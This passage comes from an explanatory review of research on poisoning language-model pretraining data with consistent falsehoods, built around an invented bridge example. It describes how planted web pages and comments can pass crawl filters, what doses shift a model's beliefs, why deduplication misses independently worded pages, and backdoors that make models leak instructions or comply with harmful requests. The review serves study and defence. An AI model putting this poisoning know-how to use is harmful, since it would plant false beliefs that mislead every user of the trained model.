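# Poisoning pretraining data with internally consistent falsehoods

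## Pretraining, data poisoning and the two kinds of false content

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge of the world from text on the public web. Anyone can write on the web, so anyone can try to put a falsehood where a future model will learn from it. Data poisoning means deliberately placing content in training data to change what the trained model says or does.

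Careless errors in pretraining data tend to contradict one another, while someone deliberately spreading a false story will write pages that agree. Researchers have only recently started to test whether consistent falsehoods are harder to correct. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as consistent and on when the correction comes.

### How a model learns from text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model does this repeatedly across a huge corpus. Nobody has to label the text, because the token that actually comes next serves as the right answer. This teaches the model more than grammar. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "The square root of 4 is", where a model that reliably predicts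 the next word has learned some arithmetic.

The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which at each position comes down to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −log p(next token)

Suppose an invented bridge, the Vellan Bridge, opened in 1931, and a training page gives that year. If the model assigned "1931" a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is 0.69 (using natural logarithms and treating the year as one token). If it assigned a probability of only 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Training averages these losses over a batch of text and adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the average.

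The loss formula has no term for truth, so training on a page that gives 1947 makes the model more likely to predict 1947, just as a page that gives 1931 makes it more likely to predict 1931. When pages disagree and nothing in the surrounding text tells them apart, the loss is lowest if the model's probabilities match the frequencies. With 40 pages for 1931 and 60 for 1947, those probabilities are 40% and 60%. But pages usually do differ in style and subject, and a model can learn to expect one year after one sort of text and the other year after another.

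### From web crawl to chatbot

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes snapshots of the web. Many developers do not reveal what they do with it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, so readers can trace what happens to the web pages.

They reduced each page to plain text and then dropped pages that came from blocklisted addresses, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repeated phrases, or were not in English. They then deduplicated the corpus, deleting first exact copies, then near-copies (such as one article on several sites with different headers and footers), and finally long passages that recurred across the corpus.

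| Stage of the Olmo 3 web pipeline | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Crawled pages | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Web documents in the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The step between the last two rows is a quality filter. A small classifier scored every document after training on chatbot conversations and explanatory answers as good examples and general web text as bad ones. The score therefore measures how closely a page resembles helpful writing, and a clear, well-organised page about the Vellan Bridge opening in 1947 could score very well. No step in the web pipeline compares a page's claims with a reference. The final mix held 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% of them from Common Crawl and 0.04% from Wikipedia and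 Wikibooks.

Newer pipelines are similar. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes putting Common Crawl pages through text extraction, rule-based cleaning, deduplication and model-based quality filters, and adds a classifier for prohibited content. The training data for *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) includes three open web corpora with different names that all derive from Common Crawl. Deduplication across sources removed 11.6% of the tokens, most of them because those three corpora overlapped. A page that gets into Common Crawl can therefore reach many models by several routes.

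A freshly pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant. Developers improve it through post-training, in which they train the model on example answers, then on preferences between pairs of answers, and often with further rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. They can also run continued pretraining, which is further next-token prediction on new documents after the first run has ended. The stages differ greatly in how much computing they require. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine. Retraining such a model from scratch to remove one false claim would mean repeating all of this work.

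### What the adversary can do

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) gave early evidence that the threat is serious by showing that an outsider could get chosen content into widely used datasets, though it reported no known real attacks of this kind. Nobody can check billions of crawled items by hand. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines the attacker's capability as control over a subset of the training data, gained by inserting or modifying samples.

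An adversary who wants to spread a false belief may need only limited influence over pretraining data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, assume an ordinary web user who can publish text and test filtering tools that developers have released. This user cannot see or change the training code, the data or the model, and does not choose which pages the crawler collects. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, likewise assume an adversary who cannot control the order of the documents or post-training, and does not know the model's design. However, they assume that this adversary's documents are certain to enter the corpus, up to a fixed share of it.

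Graf and colleagues tried to estimate how often text planted in reader comments would reach a pretraining corpus. They replaced existing comments with planted text in their own copies of crawled pages, then ran the result through the Olmo 3 filters. About 3.4% of pages carried comments, 71.9% of the substituted comments came through text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl, about twice Wikipedia's share of the same training corpus (0.067%). The estimate is rough because the team posted nothing on live sites, where spam protection would presumably lower the figure, and because another developer's filters would give a different one.

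The dose, or amount of planted content a model is trained on, can be measured as a number of documents or as a share of the data, and a dose that is constant by one measure can vary widely by the other. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 250 planted documents in models of several sizes, which made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

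### Behaviours with a trigger, beliefs without one

Much of the research on poisoning concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Zhang and colleagues planted three backdoors, which made a model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. Their fourth attack, which needed no trigger, made models favour one product over another or make simple factual errors, such as saying that California is larger than Texas. It could affect every user who raised the subject. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) names this route, in which false content enters during training and nothing in the later prompt has to activate it.

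Evidence about backdoors applies only partly to false beliefs. A backdoor trigger is typically a phrase that hardly occurs elsewhere, so no accurate text competes with the planted examples. But a false year for the Vellan Bridge has to compete with every page that gives the true one. An amount of poisoned data that is ample for creating a backdoor may therefore be far too small to instill a false belief.

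False beliefs are easier to find than backdoors, which stay hidden from a tester who does not know the trigger. Anyone can use a direct probe, which is a question about the planted fact itself, such as when the bridge opened. But Tian and Rizoiu found that models could pass a direct probe and still make worse decisions that depended on the fact.

### Scattered errors and consistent falsehood

Suppose that 40 web pages give the true year for the Vellan Bridge, 1931, and that an adversary adds 60 false ones.

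In the scattered version, each of the 60 pages gives a different wrong year, such as 1894, 1926 or 1958, so no single false account emerges. In the consistent version, all 60 pages give 1947 and name the same builder, a firm founded just after the war. They also describe the same opening ceremony, with a mayor who took office in 1946, and several quote a newspaper report from the following morning.

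Frequency alone can make a consistent falsehood more damaging than scattered errors. A model that only matches frequencies gives 1931 a probability of 40% in both cases. That makes 1931 the most likely answer when the errors are scattered, because each wrong year gets only 1%, but not when a consistent falsehood gives a single wrong year 60%. The difference is not evidence that the model prefers either truth or coherent stories. Any experiment on the subject has to rule out this explanation before its results can show that consistency has any further effect.

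Correcting one detail of a consistent falsehood may well not be enough. In the consistent version, details about a builder, a mayor and a newspaper all support the false year, 1947, and a correction that restores only the year leaves those details in place. Real misinformation often combines false claims in this way. Tian and Rizoiu recount that during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact taken some kind of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The posts got both the number and the nature of the offence wrong, and a correction could fix the number but leave the arson claim unchanged.

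### Four things "consistent" can mean

The simplest form is one claim repeated, such as a single page about 1947 copied sixty times. This only increases how often the claim appears, and deduplication removes many of the copies. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, exact copies alone made up 67% of the documents that had passed the first filters.

Agreement between documents is a different case, in which sixty separately written pages, perhaps including a travel guide, a school project and an engineer's obituary, all date the opening to 1947. Because the pages share a claim but little wording, deduplication, which compares wording, would probably not remove them.

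Agreement between related claims is the fit between the year, the builder and the mayor, and it can exist within a single page. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately created it by describing a world in which each false claim holds, with background, supporting reasoning and implications. One reason was that a bare falsehood raises awkward questions, such as whether the Earth's year would change length if gravity followed an inverse cube law. This kind of agreement doesn't require repetition. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) applied one wrong rule to every mathematical problem of a given type, so the errors formed a system even though each problem appeared only twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly.

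Finally, apparently independent sources can agree, such as a local paper, an engineering society and a family history site with no visible connection. Human readers rightly give such agreement a lot of weight, because independent witnesses seldom make the same mistake. Influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to spread chosen narratives while hiding who is behind them, exploit this habit. It is less clear whether a model in training gives such agreement any weight, since extraction to plain text removes much of what would show a reader where a page came from. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work in which models settled conflicts by how often a claim appeared, or in favour of sources that looked trustworthy.

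The consistent version of the bridge story has all four properties, so if it proves harder to correct than the scattered version, that alone does not show which of them was responsible.

### Where a correction can come in

A correction is any step meant to restore the true answer. There are at least five places for one, roughly in order of time:

1. Competing true text during training. The 40 honest pages about the bridge sit in the same corpus and pull the weights toward 1931.
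2. Warning labels. A publisher or developer can leave the false page in place and mark it as false. This can backfire: Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found that training on documents which flagged a claim as false led models to treat it as true.
3. Later training on clean or true documents. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor fade slowly under further clean training. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments truthful training brought the fact back, but not the decisions built on it.
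4. Post-training. The same instruction tuning left about 40% of the planted effect in the smallest models that Graf and colleagues trained and under 15% in the two largest.
5. A challenge in conversation. A user can object, or produce the evidence. Slocum and colleagues had a second model argue for four turns against claims planted by synthetic document finetuning (training an existing model on many machine-written documents that treat a claim as true), and most of the claims held, though the most absurd ones were fragile.

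A falsehood can survive at one of these points but not at another. Persuading a chatbot that a claim is false affects only that conversation, while further training changes the model for every user.

### Three views

One view is that consistency matters most, because training tends to filter out scattered errors but not a false account whose parts fit together. Krestnikov's work comes closest to testing this. It started from the idea that a model can store a coherent false rule more compactly than a set of unrelated mistakes, but Krestnikov now treats that idea as motivation, not as a mechanism the experiments measured.

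Another view is that quantity and plausibility matter more, so a model will learn a false claim that appears often enough in its training data and does not conflict too much with everything else it has learned. For example, in *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) overwrote specific facts by repeating plausible false claims during continued pretraining.

The remaining view is that search is more dangerous than training, because a chatbot that looks up web pages while answering can repeat false claims from a page that no model was trained on. NIST classes control over such pages as a separate capability from control over training data. An adversary may find control over web pages much easier to get.

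## The view that consistency protects a falsehood

The argument for worrying most about consistent falsehoods is largely theoretical, and it starts from how easy they are to learn. A single false account can generate any number of false statements, so a model that has stored the account has to learn little more to produce them. People who know their subject also tend to agree, and a model that has learned this pattern may treat a coordinated falsehood as expertise. But pages that agree only with one another are also fairly easy to recognise, which could work against the adversary.

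### What a falsehood costs to store

The minimum description length principle treats learning as a form of compression. The simplest version, as *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* sets it out, picks the hypothesis that minimises the sum of two lengths in bits:

L(M) + L(D|M)

Here L(M) is the length of a description of the model M, and L(D|M) is the length of a description of the data D for a reader who already has the model. A crude model leaves most of the data still to be described, while a model that lists the data leaves nothing to describe but is as long as the data itself. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the principle as a formalisation of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler explanation.

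Language model training already reduces one term of the sum, L(D|M). An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for an outcome with probability p, so the cross-entropy loss is L(D|M) in different units. The loss doesn't include L(M), so the argument depends on the assumption that something else keeps L(M) small, such as limited room in the network or a tendency of training to find simple solutions.

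For the Vellan Bridge, the data are the years on the 40 true pages and the 60 false ones. If there are 128 possible years, specifying one takes 7 bits, because 2⁷ = 128.

| Part of the description | Scattered errors | Consistent falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| The true year | 7 bits | 7 bits |
| The false year or years | 420 bits | 7 bits |
| Which pages are true and which are false | 97 bits | 97 bits |
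| Total | 524 bits | 111 bits |

Sixty scattered years have nothing in common that would shorten the list, so each takes its own 7 bits, whether the list sits inside the model or alongside the data. The year 1947 takes 7 bits once, exactly as 1931 does. (The 97 bits are a little under one per page, because a 40–60 split is slightly easier to describe than an even one.)

A single date cannot show why this should favour the truth, because 1931 already appears more often than any of the sixty scattered years. The argument needs many related facts. Suppose websites report the age of the bridge in fifty different years, and for each year one site gives the right age and another gives a wrong one. Right and wrong ages are then equally common. The right ages all follow from one rule, which is to subtract 1931 from the year. If the wrong ages are unrelated, a model has to memorise all fifty and learns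 nothing it could use for a fifty-first year, so a model with limited capacity would do better to keep the rule. But if every wrong age comes from subtracting 1947, the false rule is as short as the true one and extends just as well to new years, so the model has no basis for choosing between them.

That equality lasts only as long as the false account conflicts with little else in the corpus. If the corpus includes a photograph of traffic on the bridge in 1938, a description built on the true date needs no addition to fit it, but one built on 1947 has to record it as an exception.

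From this reasoning, Krestnikov predicts that when correct and false answers are equally frequent, a model should give correct answers more than half of the probability against random errors, but only about half against a coherent false rule. A more ambitious prediction is that the truth's advantage should grow with the length of the falsehood's description. For instance, if the false answer to each problem follows a rule chosen at random from several, the description has to record every choice, which should give the truth an advantage again. Krestnikov's tests supported the first prediction, at least in larger models, but not the second.

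All of this describes an idealised learner, and only experiments can show whether it holds for real networks. There is reason to doubt it, because large networks have enough capacity to memorise their training data and may not need short descriptions. As Yang and colleagues note, researchers still dispute whether Occam-style reasoning applies to such networks. Their own results suggest that compression is related to generalisation. They had image classifiers predict each new block of training labels before learning from it, added up the losses, and subtracted the finished network's loss on the same data. They used the difference as a proxy for the length of the model. On two standard image collections, it correlated at 0.9 or higher with how much worse the networks did on new images than on training images. These results concern how well a network generalises from one body of data, and they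 don't show which of two contradictory accounts a language model will adopt.

The 97 bits for telling true pages from false ones can also shrink. If every page that gives 1947 has the same odd style, the style already shows which account the page follows, so no further bits are needed. A model can then store both accounts in few bits and keep them apart. The effect on users then depends on which account the model uses when asked about the bridge.

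### Truthful personas

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) gave an influential answer in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. A model that only matched frequencies would repeat whatever was most common, so they set out to explain why researchers had been able to tell from models' internal activations whether a statement was true.

Their explanation is that models learn about authors. No author is right about everything, so a model can't learn a general notion of truth by imitating just one. But authors who tend to be right may share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model could use these features to group such authors into a "truthful persona", infer from a text whether that kind of author wrote it, and continue the text accordingly.

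To test whether this depends on the training data, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic equations, each starting with the name of its invented author. Each operator symbol had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 could give 5 or 1. The researchers picked one meaning at random and called it true. Truthful authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful authors used it at most 20% of the time.

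In one version of the data, two authors were mostly right about every operator and two were mostly wrong. In the other, each of the four was right about a different set of operators, so knowing that an author was right about one operator did not help predict whether they were right about another. The team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model was about to give the true answer. They used half of the operators for training and the other half for testing. The probe did better, and its results varied less, when the data contained a group of generally truthful authors.

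A further experiment used seven authors and four operators, with four of the authors never using the fourth operator in training. When the data contained a truthful group, the model answered questions about the fourth operator truthfully for an author who had been right about the other three, and falsely for one who had been wrong about them. Without such a group there was no clear pattern. The model gave mostly false answers even for the most truthful of the four authors, apparently because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about that operator.

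The researchers chose the true meanings at random, so these were no simpler or more accurate than the false ones. The model had learned which authors belonged together, but only the researchers labeled one group "truthful". The untruthful authors were just as coherent a group, and the model extended their errors to the new operator in the same way.

The team also used probes on the model's last layer to look for the answers. The probes recovered the true answer in 92–100% of cases and the false answer in 79–96%, far more often than the answer to an unrelated operation, whichever author's name came first. The model seems to compute both answers and then pick one. Joshi and colleagues suggest that this could explain why fine-tuning makes models more truthful so easily, because it only has to change which answer the model picks. If large models work the same way, they would still compute the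 false answer after such fine-tuning.

Their evidence from a larger model is suggestive but harder to interpret. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on truthful answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The share of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human raters. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers cut the automatic score to 10%. Learning a fact about blood types doesn't help a model answer questions about the climate, so the team concluded that fine-tuning had activated a general persona. However, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and the model may have learned that instead. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

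### Passing as reliable, or standing apart

If the persona hypothesis is right, whether a model treats a consistent falsehood as true depends on the pages it appears in. Suppose the sixty pages about 1947 seem to be written by well-informed people and are accurate about everything except the bridge. A model that groups authors by such features would group these pages with those by reliable authors, and nothing else about the pages would count against the false year.

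Consistency could also work against the adversary. Suppose the false pages share features that most writing about bridges lacks, such as a recurring grievance or a stock of other false claims. A model can lower its loss by learning that pages of this sort give 1947 and other pages give 1931. When a user then asks in neutral words when the bridge opened, the question doesn't resemble the false pages, so the model would probably answer 1931. The planted year would appear mainly for users whose wording already resembles the campaign's. If sixty unconnected authors each made a different mistake, their pages would share no features that a model could use to set them apart.

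A model may not need stylistic cues to tell truthful text from false text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, proposed that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so a model would benefit from tracking whether a text has been accurate so far. Of the event mentions that annotators were certain about in a collection of 2,913 news articles, about 2% referred to events that had not happened. These mentions clearly clustered, with two appearing in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. However, whether a reported event took place is only a rough measure of whether an article is truthful.

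They then trained small models on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random. Recognising which kind of pair it is reading saves a model up to

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the second statement, where ρ is the share of correct pairs. That comes to a full bit when half the pairs are correct, and only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the models learned the distinction. They first memorised the correct facts, within about 1,000 batches of training, and only after about 7,500 did they begin to represent whether the first statement was true. From then on they put less probability on the memorised answer when a false statement came before it. Llama 3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model, behaved in a similar way, and gave the right answer about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones.

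The false statements used to train these small models were random, so the most a model could do after reading one was become less confident. A consistent falsehood gives a model more to learn. After reading that the bridge opened in 1947, it could predict the postwar builder and the mayor who took office in 1946. Training therefore rewards the model more for recognising the false account, but also for learning it in detail. "True" in this setup meant only the answer that the training data usually gave, so a false year on 60 pages out of 100 would have counted as true.

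Newer evidence also indicates that a model can make false claims in character without treating them as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and used probes to score outdated beliefs on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character made the model convincing in the role but moved their scores by only 0.05, and the model defended the beliefs in just 14% of cases when challenged. Training that instilled a character more thoroughly moved the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the beliefs 62% of the time. The largest shift, 0.28, was for false claims about historical atrocities in a version of the model that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly malicious.

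So whether voice and belief stay separate depends on the training, and none of these methods is much like pretraining on planted web pages. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may respond to something close to truth, such as coherence or how likely a statement is to appear, rather than truth itself. Models may not have a single representation of truth at all. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds on the persona hypothesis but cites work arguing that models represent truth in several ways, some general and some specific to a field. A model might then distinguish reliable from unreliable writing about medicine but not about local history.

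### Formal style and agreement with the majority

Joshi and colleagues left open which features mark out a reliable author. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested some candidates in *Formality is Favored*. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two biographies that differed in birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. The two biographies were in different styles, such as those of a newspaper and a novel. Each appeared in five wordings, so neither was more frequent. After fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on both, they counted how often the model gave more probability to the facts from one style than to those from the other. A score of 50% means no preference.

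| First style against second | Score for the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% |

These preferences were moderate and uneven. The preference for newspapers over novels was 80% on birth dates but only 55% on employers. Similarity between training text and test text doesn't explain the preferences, because the newspaper version was still preferred (64.8%) when the test sentences imitated a novel. In Pythia, a family of models in several sizes, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. It also appeared in two Chinese models.

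Li and colleagues suggested that models favour styles and sources that usually agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and opened each biography of an invented person with the name of a newspaper from one group. For some of these people, they added biographies in a neutral style that matched one group's version or the other's. When the added biographies supported the two groups equally, the model showed almost no preference. When nine in ten supported the first group, the model came to favour that group's version of other people's lives too, including people for whom no neutral text supported either version. The same thing happened when both groups used one newspaper name and differed only in volume number, below or above 1,000.

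The preference for newspapers over novels was just as changeable. It disappeared when neutral biographies supported the two styles equally, and reversed when nine in ten of them supported the novels.

A source's agreement with other text on one set of facts can therefore affect how much weight the model gives it on others. This makes the consistency view more precise. Scattered errors don't agree with each other or with other text, so they should reduce the weight given to any style or source in which they often appear. A consistent falsehood benefits from agreement only if its pages make up much of the training text on a subject, or if they agree with other text about everything else. A small campaign that contradicts most of the corpus should lose weight, even if its own pages agree with each other.

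The experiments give this view only limited support. The biographies described invented people, so the false ones had no established knowledge to overcome. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned an already trained model on synthetic text. They did not test the hypothesis in pretraining, where they think the preferences arise, because it would have required too much compute.

Later studies of how models weigh sources have mostly put the conflicting claims in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, buildings and organisations, and attributed each table to a made-up source. The models favoured government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference, so a fairly stable ranking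 of sources gave limited protection against repetition. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that when real sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Reddit contradicted each other, no model consistently sided with the reliable one, and GPT-4o often favoured whichever came last. The two results are compatible because Schuster and colleagues measured average shifts in probability, and a model can favour credible sources on average while often getting individual cases wrong.

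### What is true and what sounds true

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that a model's sense of truth comes and goes during training, whereas all of the accounts above describe it as building up gradually. They tested copies of Olmo 3 and of Apertus, another open model family, saved at many points during pretraining. Each prompt began with obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labelled with the correct verdicts. The model then had to judge claims whose plausibility was misleading, which were either surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, or common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

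A model would do well on these if it had learned to go by what is true, and badly if it had learned to go by what sounds true. The models switched back and forth between the two during training rather than improving steadily. The team saw the same pattern on a range of other tasks, and some of the swings were huge. On simple sums where the worked examples suggested a misleading pattern, the larger Olmo 3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

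Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the swings. A single further training step barely changed the results, and averaging five saved copies of the model reduced the swings without removing them. They think that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training may determine which one prevails. Larger models used the general solution more often, but they also switched back and forth on harder tasks.

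A consistent false account of the bridge, with its builder, its mayor and its newspaper report, is plausible. If a model switches between judging by truth and judging by plausibility, its resistance to such an account may also vary during training. An experiment that tests only one saved copy of the model could find strong resistance or none, depending on when the researchers saved that copy.

Results from the same models also cast some doubt on the compression argument. Wen and colleagues checked whether several measures of a network's internal complexity could predict which saved copies generalised well. The average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, but picking the best layer for each measure gave about 0.4 even for random numbers. The copies that generalised well were sometimes simple by these measures and sometimes complex. This offers little support for the assumption that good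 solutions are simple, but it doesn't refute the idea that training favours short descriptions, because activations and gradients are only rough proxies for description length.

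## The view that quantity and plausibility matter more

An adversary may not need to invent a consistent set of supporting falsehoods. If enough pages state that the Vellan Bridge opened in 1947, a model can learn that date even if none of them mention the postwar builder, the mayor or the newspaper report. This view requires no assumptions about short descriptions or truthful personas.

Plausibility matters because it affects how far training has to move the model. A convenient measure is the log-odds of an answer with probability p:

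ln(p / (1 − p))

If a model gives the false year a probability of 10% before it sees any planted text, raising that to 50% means increasing the log-odds by about 2.2. If the probability starts at 0.01%, the log-odds have to increase by about 9.2. An absurd claim should therefore need more training than a believable one, and Slocum and colleagues found that less plausible claims took more documents to plant.

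### One-line claims in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence because they poisoned pretraining itself. They trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, an open training corpus. Planted text made up 0.1% of the total. An unpoisoned model of each size served as a control.

The belief test covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual comparisons. The team picked the favoured brand at random, but in the factual comparisons they always favoured the wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each comparison, with an answer favouring each side. The team used 40 for training and kept 10 for testing. In the planted documents, a user asked a question and an assistant gave the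 favoured answer, for instance that Citroen offers better roadside assistance than Renault. The documents included no larger account to support these claims.

The team scored models only after post-training, by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the two answers to each test question. For models fresh from pretraining they gave examples instead, such as a 7-billion-parameter model that recommended HP printers over Epson ones and cited HP's wider range and better paper handling. After post-training, the poisoned models still chose the planted answer more often than the controls did, for both products and facts. The chart of these increases ends at 25 percentage points, so the planted text only partly shifted the models toward the planted answers.

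Examples from before post-training are not enough to work out how much of the effect post-training removed. Graf and colleagues measured both stages in smaller models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They reused three of the product comparisons and wrote 60 questions and answers for each by hand, planting 40 and testing on the other 20. The planted text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens. Before instruction tuning, the models clearly favoured the planted brand, by a similar amount at every size. Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, particularly in the larger models.

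The 0.1% dose in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues involved a lot of repetition. It came to 100 million tokens, or about a million for each comparison. Each comparison had only 40 questions, with answers of a sentence or two, so each exchange must have appeared hundreds of times. The team added this text to a corpus that others had already cleaned, and a developer who deduplicated afterwards would probably have deleted much of the added text.

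The models were also easier to poison than a commercial chatbot would be, because they had little knowledge for a false claim to displace. They had seen about 5% of the data in a full training run and averaged 47–51% on eight standard benchmarks, while fully trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 56% and 63%.

### Facts that a model already knows

Churina and colleagues instead started with four already trained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which makes their experiment a better test of whether repetition can overwrite existing knowledge. They chose 52 well-established facts, mostly from a collection of general knowledge questions, and paired each correct answer with a believable wrong one, such as the tiger as the fastest land animal or Marseille as the capital of France. They then wrote many passages for each answer in the styles of news, encyclopaedias,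 forums, social media and academic writing, and continued pretraining the models on these passages.

Their "poisoning ratio" is the share of false passages in a training corpus that contained only passages about the test facts. At a ratio of 50%, half of the passages about the capital of France gave it as Marseille. At 100%, the model saw no true statement of these facts during the further training. The Vellan Bridge example, with 60 false pages and 40 true ones, has a ratio of 60% regardless of how large the rest of the web is.

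| False share of the passages | Answers that gave the planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

Churina and colleagues report in their abstract that ratios of 50–100% flipped more than 55% of answers, but their detailed results support this figure only for ratios of 90% and 100%.

Typically, a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version. Excluding those, the results come fairly close to simple frequency matching. At a ratio of 10%, the 3-billion-parameter model gave the planted answer 8% of the time and the correct one 64% of the time, so 11% of the answers that matched either version were false. At 50%, that share comes to between 36% and 51% across the models. The models' original pretraining seems to have given the truth only a small advantage, if any.

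A model would keep preferring the same answers for a long stretch of training and then switch quickly. When all the passages were false, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps, so a developer who tested the model just before then might have seen nothing wrong. Common, concrete facts moved further than specialised ones, which is hard to reconcile with any simple theory that the best-known facts are the hardest to overwrite.

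Activation patching reversed some of the damage. In this method, researchers run the same question through a clean copy of the model, take its internal state at one layer, and insert it at the same point in the poisoned copy. This restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases, but worked less well where the model preferred the false answer more strongly. The later layers mattered most. On the question about the fastest animal, a poisoned model still favoured "cheetah" through about the first 70% of its layers and switched to "tiger" only near the end. Joshi and colleagues had seen something similar in small arithmetic models, which computed both the true and the false answer before choosing one. But patching requires a clean copy of the model, which a developer could use instead of the poisoned one.

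A model can also generate an explanation that the adversary left out. When Churina and colleagues prompted poisoned models to explain their answers, models from early in training produced fluent but false reasons. One explanation was that helium has the atomic number 4 because its nucleus contains four protons. Later in training, the explanations broke down into repetition, though the false answers remained. However, at least one planted passage did include supporting detail. Written in an academic style, it called a hockey puck a "ball" and described how manufacturers make the ball and why its bounce matters. Some of the models' ability to produce explanations may have come from such passages.

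### Bare statements and true controls

Tian and Rizoiu tested falsehoods with even less support. They continued training eight models on bare statements, such as that the capital of France is Berlin, and trained control models on the same text with the true capitals. After 1,000 false statements per fact, the models preferred the false capital on 95.8–100% of direct probes. After 500, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases.

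Berlin is not a believable capital of France, so enough repetition can apparently make up for a lack of plausibility in direct probes. The planted answer gained far less in decisions that depended on the capital.

Further training can lower a model's scores on general tests even when the text is true. Churina and colleagues blamed false content for a sharp fall on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. But the score of their 3-billion-parameter model fell by 0.12 to 0.16 with false passages in the mix, and by about 0.15 to 0.17 when they trained the same model on clean text. At that size, the further training alone can account for the whole loss. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar pattern on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Their model scored 4.39 points lower after training on false capitals, but only 0.31 points lower than one trained on true capitals, a difference that was not statistically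 significant.

Extra repetition has limits too. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts, varying the number of documents for each. The model's rate of belief in false facts rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500. These figures are far below those of Tian and Rizoiu. The gap shows that results from direct probes are poor evidence of how fully a model has taken up a claim. Because the two studies measured belief differently, it doesn't show that one way of writing the documents works better than the other.

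### Medical misinformation that benchmarks missed

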